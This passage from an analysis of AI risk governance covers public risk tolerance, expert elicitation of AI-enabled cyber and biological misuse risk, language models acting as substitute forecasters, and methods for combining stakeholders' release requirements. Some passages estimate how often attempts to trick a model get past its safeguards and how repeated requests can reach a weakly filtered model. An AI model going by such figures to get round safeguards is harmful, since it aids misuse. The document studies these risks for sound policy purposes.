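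There is better evidence on whom the public trusts. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 84 per cent feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, finds that people have low to middling trust in companies to govern themselves, and often not much more in governments. Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* exercise were more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk.

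These findings support having an independent regulator, but they don't establish what it should permit. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) argues on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI should be "safe before sale", which much of the public seems to want. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk counts as "safe". Medicines regulators, for example, approve drugs that they know will harm a few patients.

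### Could a tolerated probability become a limit?

Even if a pollster asked a large sample for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, a regulator could not simply adopt the result.

The question doesn't give a period. Someone who answers "1 per cent" may be thinking of the rest of the century. If a regulator applied that figure to each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 75 years would be

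1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.53

or more than half. The answer also depends on whether the person has in mind one model, one company or the whole industry.

The regulator would then have to combine the answers. If five people said zero, one in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 per cent and 10 per cent, the median would be 1 in 10,000, but the mean would be 2.2 per cent, 220 times as high, almost entirely because of the person who said 10 per cent. The gap was smaller in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Even a limit set at the median would expose two of the five people to more risk than they said they would accept. If the regulator had to stay within everyone's limit, the person who said zero could block every AI system.

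The question also leaves out what people would get in return. By Fischhoff's reasoning, people can't give a stable answer without this, because they accept risks as part of an option. A patient waiting for a cure might accept far more risk from a model that speeds up drug research than from one that writes advertisements. A better survey would describe several options, such as releasing a model now, restricting it to vetted laboratories or waiting a year for better safeguards. It would give the benefits and the probability of harm for each, then vary the probability until the person chose a different option. The organisers could then see which benefits had changed people's minds.

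Few people could judge acceptable risk well in a ten-minute poll. Citizens' assemblies give a varied group of residents more time to hear evidence and deliberate. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear, because that is a judgement about shared purposes. In 2025, the EPFL AI Center helped show that an assembly on AI is practical, when a panel from French-speaking Switzerland met in person for four full days, after a survey of the wider population, to produce proposals for the authorities. Its brief was to gather people's concerns and expectations about AI in general. An assembly on tolerable risk would need a narrower brief, with specific options and expert estimates of the danger of each.

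Even rough answers could be useful if the limits people chose were far from the estimated risk. Suppose nine in ten members of such an assembly rejected any option with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths over five years, whatever its benefits. If experts put the chance at 12 per cent, the risk would be 120 times that limit, and it would hardly matter how the regulator combined the answers. If the experts' estimate were 1 in 2,000, with a plausible range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, the assembly's answers would not be enough to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The regulator would have to decide how large a safety margin to require, and defend that decision to the people who had asked for less risk.

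## How experts have estimated the risk of AI misuse

A regulator that had set a limit would still need a risk estimate to compare with it. Too few attacks made with AI have been recorded to calculate one from past cases, so researchers have begun asking experts. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored developers' safety frameworks, has asked them about cyberattacks, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked them about epidemics.

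### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better advice on biosecurity, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula.

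The experts use the discussion to share evidence, test each other's reasoning and find out whether they have all understood the question in the same way. It is not meant to produce agreement, so an expert who still disagrees with the rest can keep the same answer, and it counts in the result.

For each quantity, the experts answer a four-part question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
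3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them think about the evidence for each. The confidence scale in the last part starts at 50 per cent because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range.

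The confidence figure also allows organisers to compare ranges. If two experts both give a lowest value of 20, a highest of 40 and a best guess of 30, but one is 60 per cent sure and the other 90 per cent, their answers mean different things. A simple way to convert both into 80 per cent ranges is to stretch or shrink them in proportion:

first expert: 30 ± 10 × 80/60, or about 17 to 43

second expert: 30 ± 10 × 80/90, or about 21 to 39

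When the true answers are available, organisers can check the confidence figures too.

When experts estimate the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the fourth part because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. Hemming and colleagues limit structured elicitation to scientific questions and exclude value judgements.

### A pilot with five usable sets of answers

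AI developers mostly report what their models can do in tests. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's attempt to turn a test score into a probability of harm. The researchers imagined a criminal group attacking a large company and divided the risk into parts, from the number of such groups to the money the company would lose. Experts estimated only one part, the chance that the group gets malicious software working once it has access to the company's systems. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25 per cent for a group not using AI.

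The test was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from human competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. SaferAI chose five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle the criminals' AI model could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and answer, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to answer again. They gave single probabilities instead of using the four-part question, so the pilot didn't record how unsure each expert was.

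SaferAI invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after an hour, so seven answered everything. SaferAI then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The table gives the final estimates of the remaining five, who had worked in two separate groups.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Average of the five (%) |
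|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 | 27 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 | 36 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A model that had mastered the benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

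The average for the hardest puzzle was 58 per cent, but nobody on the panel held that view. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. Each group settled on its view in conversation, so the pilot is closer to having two independent opinions than five. If one of the three members of group A had shared group B's view instead, the average would have been about 51 per cent.

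Murray and colleagues reply, correctly, that small panels are common in Delphi studies because leading experts are hard to recruit. But a panel of five is easier to defend when its members roughly agree. More usefully, Murray and colleagues conclude from the panel's split that the greatest uncertainty may be about which tests are informative about real attacks. More puzzles would not resolve that uncertainty. The researchers recommend experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI.

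### How quickly the benchmark went out of date

When SaferAI ran the pilot, the best models could reliably solve only puzzles that had taken the fastest human team about half an hour or less. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles the company could run. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had also solved them all, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its best models.

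SaferAI's estimates therefore put current models at the top of the scale, where the experts gave estimates of 40 to 65 per cent. The scale can't show how much the risk has risen since, because a stronger model can only get the same perfect score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that older cyber benchmarks now hide large gaps between models.

Testers are replacing these benchmarks, but the new ones may not last long either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released a harder benchmark in June, and quotes Stanford University's warning that tests meant to be challenging for years now last only months. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends going beyond puzzles to tests that include active defenders. Such tests would also come closer to covering what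 group B thought the puzzles left out.

To allow for progress, SaferAI had asked about scores that no model had yet reached. This was sensible, and it kept the estimates useful for about a year. Extending them now would require a new benchmark and another panel to interpret its scores.

### Nine models of cyber risk

SaferAI's follow-up covered whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, which they hope will produce estimates that regulators and developers can compare with risk thresholds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. In each, the expected damage is the product of four factors:

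annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, a small increase in each can produce a large increase in the total. If AI raised all four by 20 per cent, the annual damage would be about 2.07 times as high (1.2⁴). An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

The researchers first estimated what each factor would be without AI, using past incidents and published statistics, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. They then needed to know how the factors would change as models became more capable, as measured by Cybench and a second benchmark based on real software flaws. They asked 43 experts to take part, and nine agreed.

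Those nine experts worked on only one scenario, in which criminals extort money from small companies. It had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert answered 50 four-part questions. They then discussed the results in a workshop and answered again. This took so much of their time that SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

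### Combining the answers by simulation

SaferAI combined the estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert thinks plausible, and multiplies the values together. The spread of results across many runs shows how uncertain the panel is about the expected annual damage. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so all experts have equal weight, whereas those on Montserrat were weighted by performance.

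Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be simpler but misleading, because a best guess can be far from the average. For the quantities that have no natural maximum, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

An expert might think an attack causes between $50,000 and $2 million of damage, most likely $200,000. The average is then $475,000, more than twice the most likely figure, because the range extends much further above that figure than below it.

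In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, spying by states and extortion of large companies. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time would hinder such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that some of the apparent drop came from how the language model expressed uncertainty. It often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it had received for a world without AI. If it had replaced the range in the example above with $150,000 to $250,000, the average would have fallen from $475,000 to $200,000, even with the same best guess.

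Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, so the result for seven of them is weak evidence of how widespread the increase in risk is. The experts' estimate for that one scenario is better evidence that AI helps criminals, although it doesn't show precisely how much.

### How far the nine experts disagreed

The nine experts differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the other quantities have no fixed upper limit. Disagreement about those quantities also grew as the AI became more capable.

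Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as might be expected if they knew that most colleagues disagreed. The correlation between range width and distance from the average, calculated separately for each expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as sure of themselves when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, perhaps after overlooking the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

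Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions at this stage. They think the results are more useful for comparing risks and deciding where to look for defences. They also defend publishing precise numbers despite the uncertainty, because critics can then identify exactly which estimate they dispute, which they can't do when a company just calls a risk "low". They add that other industries took decades to develop good methods of measuring risk.

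The argument for publishing the estimates is convincing, as the American nuclear-waste analysis also showed. That argument supports using them to find disagreements, but a company that used them to justify a release would be ignoring the researchers' own advice.

### Language models as substitute experts

Language models are attractive for studies that need thousands of estimates because they can answer that many questions without fatigue. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented identities with different specialities and compared its answers with those of the nine human experts on the one scenario that both had assessed.

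The language model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The language model also gave less weight to extreme outcomes. If the human experts were right, a regulator who relied on the language model would have greatly underestimated the risk, but nobody knows whether they were.

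The language model sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which makes little sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have given too much weight to the particular task described in each question. They also acknowledge that its estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty better than their own ranking did.

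In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. Their panels consisted entirely of language models, and another language model acted as mediator, summarising the arguments between rounds. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's follow-up, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Nobody knows the true risk of an AI-assisted attack, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a question with a known answer. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other scores and a description of the systems. On three benchmarks, the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers withheld the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the predictions became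 much worse, as expected if the panel was using that information.

The panel was less good at judging its own uncertainty. The ranges it called plausible contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. A regulator who based a safety margin on the top of those ranges would often set it too low.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates than group A. GPT-5.1's agreement with group A doesn't show that the model is accurate, because the two groups disagreed and nobody has tested whether either was right.

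The comparison with the follow-up study was more encouraging. Both language models gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom that victims pay. According to their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the instructions, a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays. The result, $165,000, is the average over all victims, but the question was only about those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median. When a question was misread in SaferAI's pilot, the researchers instead excluded two experts' answers.

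Language models are also easy to consult again when the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to reproduce a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, then gave it measurements made since. Its estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. But its original estimate for 2050 under strong warming had been about half the human experts' figure.

A panel of language models can also look more diverse than it is. Estimates from five identities given to the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after they had exchanged arguments. Estimates from two different models given the same identity differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five simulated specialists running on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. An organiser who wants several opinions should use several models and look at their answers before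 they exchange arguments.

Both studies suggest that language models can help find badly worded questions and provide provisional estimates for missing figures. They are poorly suited to judging how severe the harm could be, because their estimates differ most from people's on open-ended quantities and distant events. Being good at estimating facts also doesn't qualify them to decide what risk is acceptable for the stakeholders they simulate.

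### The risk of an epidemic before and after safeguards

SaferAI's studies assumed that attackers could use all of a model's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring residual risk by asking experts how much safeguards would help. Its 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

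Participants estimated the chance that in 2028 people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. They then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
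| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

The last row is an estimate of residual risk. Based on the medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase, cutting it from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. The remaining 0.1 points is an extra 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, or at least 100 expected deaths a year.

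No developer could achieve that reduction alone. The experts assumed that the most advanced models would all stay under their developers' control, with protection against users who try to trick them, and that major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A company that cited the 0.4 per cent figure to support a release would be relying on laws that might not exist and on the conduct of its rivals.

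*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a smaller exercise, in which one researcher estimated the risk, and six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the estimate. The two groups' medians were similar, though the uncertainty was high. Their agreement is hard to interpret because people who have seen an estimate tend to give similar ones.

### Checking the experts against known results

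Neither of SaferAI's studies used calibration questions. Murray and colleagues point out that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to the number or success of real attacks, so the experts' main answers can't be scored. But a panel could also answer related questions whose answers can soon be checked. Two results from biology show how informative such questions can be.

Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the top team on the written virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This met the condition under which the experts had raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5 per cent.

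The second result comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use the language models of mid-2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted how many beginners would complete all three tasks.

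| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, too few to say much about virologists in general, but the finding is still a reason not to choose a panel only for its members' specialist knowledge.

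The percentages in the trial correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With numbers that small, the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models available now. But if the typical forecast of 27 per cent had been right, about 20 people with AI would have succeeded.

The experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. This fits the argument of group B in SaferAI's pilot that skill at test problems may not carry over to real operations. The comparison has limits, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory.

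The trial's results led 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey to lower their estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028, and 9 to raise it. The other 30 kept theirs the same. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Giving more weight to the best predictors, as was done on Montserrat, would therefore lower the estimated risk.

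Doing so calls for caution, because the questions used to pick out those 15 people all concerned the same trial, and anyone who rightly expected beginners to struggle would have scored well on most of them. Calleo found the same problem with related calibration questions. Predicting how beginners perform in a laboratory is also only part of predicting an epidemic, because the risk depends on how many people want to cause one too.

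Estimates of cyber risk could face a similar test. Murray and colleagues note in their account of the method that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage hardly changed, someone could review the model and find the mistake. This works for frequent crimes such as extortion, but if an event were estimated to have a 0.3 per cent chance of happening each year, even decades without one would not show whether the estimate was right.

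### What an estimate needs before anyone can compare it with a limit

SaferAI's estimates would first have to include safeguards. The pilot separated an attacker's chance of getting access to a model's abilities from the chance of success with that access, and the experts estimated only the second. If attackers without access do no better than before, the two combine as follows:

chance of success = access × success with AI + (1 − access) × success without AI

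With the pilot's average of 58 per cent for the hardest puzzle, its baseline of 25 per cent, and safeguards that let one attacker in ten through, the result is

0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.28

or 28 per cent. The safeguards would have cut the increase from 33 percentage points to about 3. If eight in ten attackers got through, the chance of success would be 51 per cent.

Murray and colleagues left access out of the follow-up because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve. Developers can't simply insert the failure rate from their own tests, because an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggested that about 8.5 per cent of attempts to trick the model got past one layer of protection. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

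1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. Other layers might stop some of these attempts or lead the company to close the account, so the right figure for access depends on the whole system.

The estimates also cover only some of the harm. SaferAI's nine scenarios include economic damage but not deaths, and they cover only a small share of the possible attacks. Murray and colleagues concede that a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know its effect on total cyber risk, which nine scenarios can't show. They also didn't estimate how much AI would help defenders. They argue that attackers are likely to adopt it faster, but a regulator comparing a release with a delay would need to know how much it helps each side.

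An expected annual figure can also be the same for steady losses as for a rare disaster. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so they don't give the probability of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating such extremes separately in future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates avoid this problem because they give the probability of an event above a stated size. Whether the estimated risk is acceptable still depends on the criterion the regulator chooses. A rule that the total annual chance of such an epidemic must stay below 0.5 per cent would permit the residual risk of 0.4 per cent. A rule that AI may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance would forbid it, because AI adds ten times that much to the baseline of 0.3 per cent. The loosest limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, one in a million a year, would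 rule out even the baseline, which no regulator can eliminate.

The regulator would also have to decide whose estimate to use. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for an epidemic ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. If the limit were 0.5 per cent, the median estimate would fall within it, but at least a quarter of the panel's estimates would exceed it. Relying on the more worried experts would protect the public better if they are right, but would delay useful medical research if they are wrong. None of these panels considered how much research would justify an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic, or whether the people exposed to that risk would accept it in return for the research.

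## Proposals for combining stakeholders' requirements before an AI release

Medical researchers who want a new model and people who fear an epidemic may accept the same risk estimate and still disagree about releasing the model. Planners used multi-attribute decision analysis to address similar disagreements over nuclear waste. No AI developer, regulator or research institute appears to have published such an analysis to set an acceptance criterion for an AI system.

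Ziosi and colleagues consider such techniques largely untested for frontier AI and list the choice of method for release decisions as an open problem. They think cost-benefit analysis, which a few developers loosely follow, is poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty because it doesn't account well for effects on public goods or for harms that nobody can quantify.

Parts of a fuller analysis already exist. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, staff outline a model's intended uses and anticipated benefits, and their findings can go to a central review involving senior decision-makers. A multi-attribute analysis would start from much the same information and add weights from the people affected. In *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support*, Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues propose a formal method for deciding when to release an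 AI system, given uncertain faults, various costs and competitors. They treat the decision as a software engineering problem, so the method serves the company making it.

Developers have also said little about how they choose their limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 0 per cent each for having a process to define how much risk they tolerate. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited the same five with fuller frameworks, but found that these did not always make clear who had the authority to decide. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the frameworks they studied who had the final decision or a veto. A company that hasn't settled who can stop a release internally is not ready to share that power with outsiders.

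Researchers have proposed sharing it by weighting groups, by requiring everyone's agreement or by voting. So far these proposals exist only on paper.

### Weights for seven groups

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose that seven groups help judge how badly an AI system could damage democracy: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. The system would get a severity score between 0 and 1, based on seven kinds of risk such as surveillance and election manipulation. A safety committee could demand changes to a system that scores above 0.6 and suspend one that scores above 0.8.

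A formula gives each group k an influence score, uₖ, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

uₖ = αₖ × ln pₖ + βₖ × expertiseₖ + γₖ × impactₖ

wₖ = exp(uₖ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u₇))

Expertise is the group's technical knowledge, and impact is how severely the system affects the group. The term pₖ is roughly how plausible the group finds the severity model, which analysts fit to past incidents. Sahoo and Chhawacharia set α at 1 for every group, let β vary from 0.5 to 1.5, and let γ vary from 0.8 to 2, with the highest values for affected communities.

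With α at 1, a group's weight is proportional to

pₖ × exp(βₖ × expertiseₖ + γₖ × impactₖ)

If one group finds the model a tenth as plausible as another group does, it therefore gets a tenth of the weight, other things being equal. This penalises groups that think the analysts misjudged past incidents. The organisers on Montserrat also gave less weight to experts who scored poorly, but they had checked the experts' answers against known facts. How severely an incident harmed democracy is partly a value judgement, so a group that disagrees with the model is not necessarily mistaken.

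The other numbers also affect the weights. Suppose expertise and impact are scored from 0 to 1. An affected community scores 0.2 for expertise and 0.9 for impact, an industry group scores 0.9 and 0.3, and both have the same p and a β of 1. If γ is 2 for the community and 0.8 for industry, the community gets about 2.4 times industry's weight. If γ is 0.8 for both, the community gets four-fifths of industry's weight. Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not derive these ranges from evidence or from a principle of fairness. They also do not make clear how the group weights enter the severity score. If analysts learn the importance of each risk from past incidents, the groups may have little left to decide.

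They defend the score by arguing that every such score is political, and that explicit weights let people challenge choices that supposedly neutral assessments hide. This is a good reason to publish weights, as the US energy department did, but it doesn't justify any particular weight. They plan to test the score on past failures such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data for political campaigns. The test could show whether the score would have flagged these failures, but not whether a community deserves 2.4 times the influence of an industry.

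If the groups' priorities are too far apart, they must discuss their reasons and see how other weights would change the score. If they still disagree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. The formula therefore doesn't settle the cases where the weights matter most. Those communities get something close to a veto, and in an engineered pandemic they would include everyone. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that it is unclear who could legitimately speak for a community.

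### A lottery that every group accepts

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) describe a method in which the developer looks for a random mix of options, called a lottery, that meets every stakeholder's minimum requirement. The method does not use group weights.

Suppose a developer can release a model with light filters or strict ones. Medical researchers value light filters at 1 and strict ones at 0, hospital security staff value them the other way round, and both groups require at least 0.4. Either configuration leaves one group with 0, so neither is acceptable to both. If the developer decides by lottery, choosing light filters with probability x, the expected value is x for the researchers and 1 − x for the security staff. Both groups accept any x between 0.4 and 0.6, and an even lottery gives each group 0.5. If both required 0.6, no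 lottery could satisfy them, because their expected values always add up to 1.

With more options, stakeholder i accepts a lottery if

x₁uᵢ₁ + x₂uᵢ₂ + … + xₘuᵢₘ ≥ τᵢ

where xⱼ is the probability of option j, uᵢⱼ is its value to the stakeholder, and τᵢ is the stakeholder's requirement. In one example from Choo and colleagues, each of three options fails at least one of three stakeholders, but a mix of 25, 60 and 15 per cent satisfies everyone.

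The developer never needs to see these values, because stakeholders only say yes or no. The developer proposes a lottery and asks each stakeholder in turn whether they accept it. When someone refuses, the developer looks for the boundary at which that person's answer changes. If the researchers accept light filters and refuse strict ones, the developer might offer an even mix of the two, then a mix closer to light or strict filters depending on the answer. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven questions locate the boundary to within 1 per cent. The developer then proposes a lottery that satisfies every boundary found so far, and continues until everyone agrees or no possible lottery is left.

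A failed search proves that the listed options cannot satisfy everyone, so the developer should add safeguards or a safer mode of operation instead of looking for a better compromise. With four options, the requirements of at most four stakeholders are enough to prove this, so a regulator could see whose demands conflict. However, Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow with the number of stakeholders, so the developer of a model that could harm anyone on Earth would have to question representatives.

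Even a lottery that everyone accepts can leave one group with nothing. If the developer tosses a coin once and the result is strict filters, the researchers get 0, because the lottery met their requirement of 0.4 only on average. The researchers could refuse any lottery that might result in strict filters, but if the security staff did the same for light filters, no lottery would be possible. The method can resolve this kind of conflict only when both groups are willing to risk getting the filters they oppose.

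A developer could also run several options at once and divide requests among them. Choo and colleagues describe a system that sends 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a more robust one. Over thousands of requests, each group gets close to the average value, which answers the objection for everyday benefits such as speed. Averaging does not work for misuse, because even if only 10 per cent of requests reached a lightly filtered model, an attacker who repeated a request 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of reaching it at least once.

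Stakeholders may also set requirements that are too weak. Choo and colleagues suggest that people often judge a proposal by comparing it with the system already in use. A stakeholder who does this could accept a dangerous model because the current one is equally dangerous. Developers' arguments from marginal risk have the same weakness.

### Separate permission for each use

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI system decide, before development starts, whether it should exist for a given purpose and on what conditions. For example, they might allow software that filters job applications only if tests find that its bias is below a set limit. If the test results are unclear, they may then have to decide together whether the system has passed. The proposal draws on social choice theory, the study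 of how to turn conflicting preferences into a joint decision.

Participants would set the conditions by voting. They would first choose a small set of measures, using a voting method that represents different groups fairly. They would then set each limit at the median of the figures they propose, which reduces the influence of extreme or tactical answers. Suppose five representatives propose 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 per cent as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between ethnic groups. The limit would be the median, 4 per cent. The representative who wants 2 per cent could lower the mean from 4.6 to 4.2 by proposing 0, but the median would stay the same.

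If people set limits one at a time, it may be impossible to meet them all. For example, voters might require a filter to let through very few dangerous requests and block very few harmless ones, even though no available filter does both. Bachmann and colleagues know of no research on choosing the measures and the limits together.

Because companies often find new uses for an AI system, Bachmann and colleagues argue that each use of a general-purpose system needs its own permission. This gives people a definite set of benefits and harms to consider, which Fischhoff thought they needed. A town could accept a model for translating hospital leaflets and reject the same model for assessing suspects' statements to the police. But the process would be slow, and it would cover only uses that someone seeks permission for. Somebody would still have to authorise the release itself, because a person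 planning to make a pathogen would not apply for permission and would need only access to the model to pose a danger.

Bachmann and colleagues also recognise that some groups may deserve more influence than others, and suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group gets. Weights set by such a council would have a better claim to legitimacy than numbers chosen by two researchers, but someone would first have to choose the council's members.

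### Weighted sums, unanimity and voting

A weighted sum compares one person's loss with another's gain. Analysts often score each group's options from 0 for its worst to 100 for its best. A subscriber's worst option may be an irritating filter, while a bystander's may be a higher chance of dying in an epidemic, yet both score 0. To correct for this with weights, someone must judge how much more the bystander stands to lose, which no measurement can settle.

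With these scales, adding an option that few people want can also change the result. Suppose subscribers have 60 per cent of the weight and bystanders 40 per cent. Subscribers give light filters 100 and strict filters 0, bystanders do the reverse, and light filters win by 60 to 40. Someone then adds the option of withdrawing the model. Subscribers like withdrawal much less than strict filters, so strict filters rise to 80 on their scale. Bystanders like withdrawal best, so it takes the 100 on their scale and strict filters fall to 90. Strict filters now win by 84 to 60, although nobody has changed their mind about either kind of filter. Analysts can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone adds or removes options.

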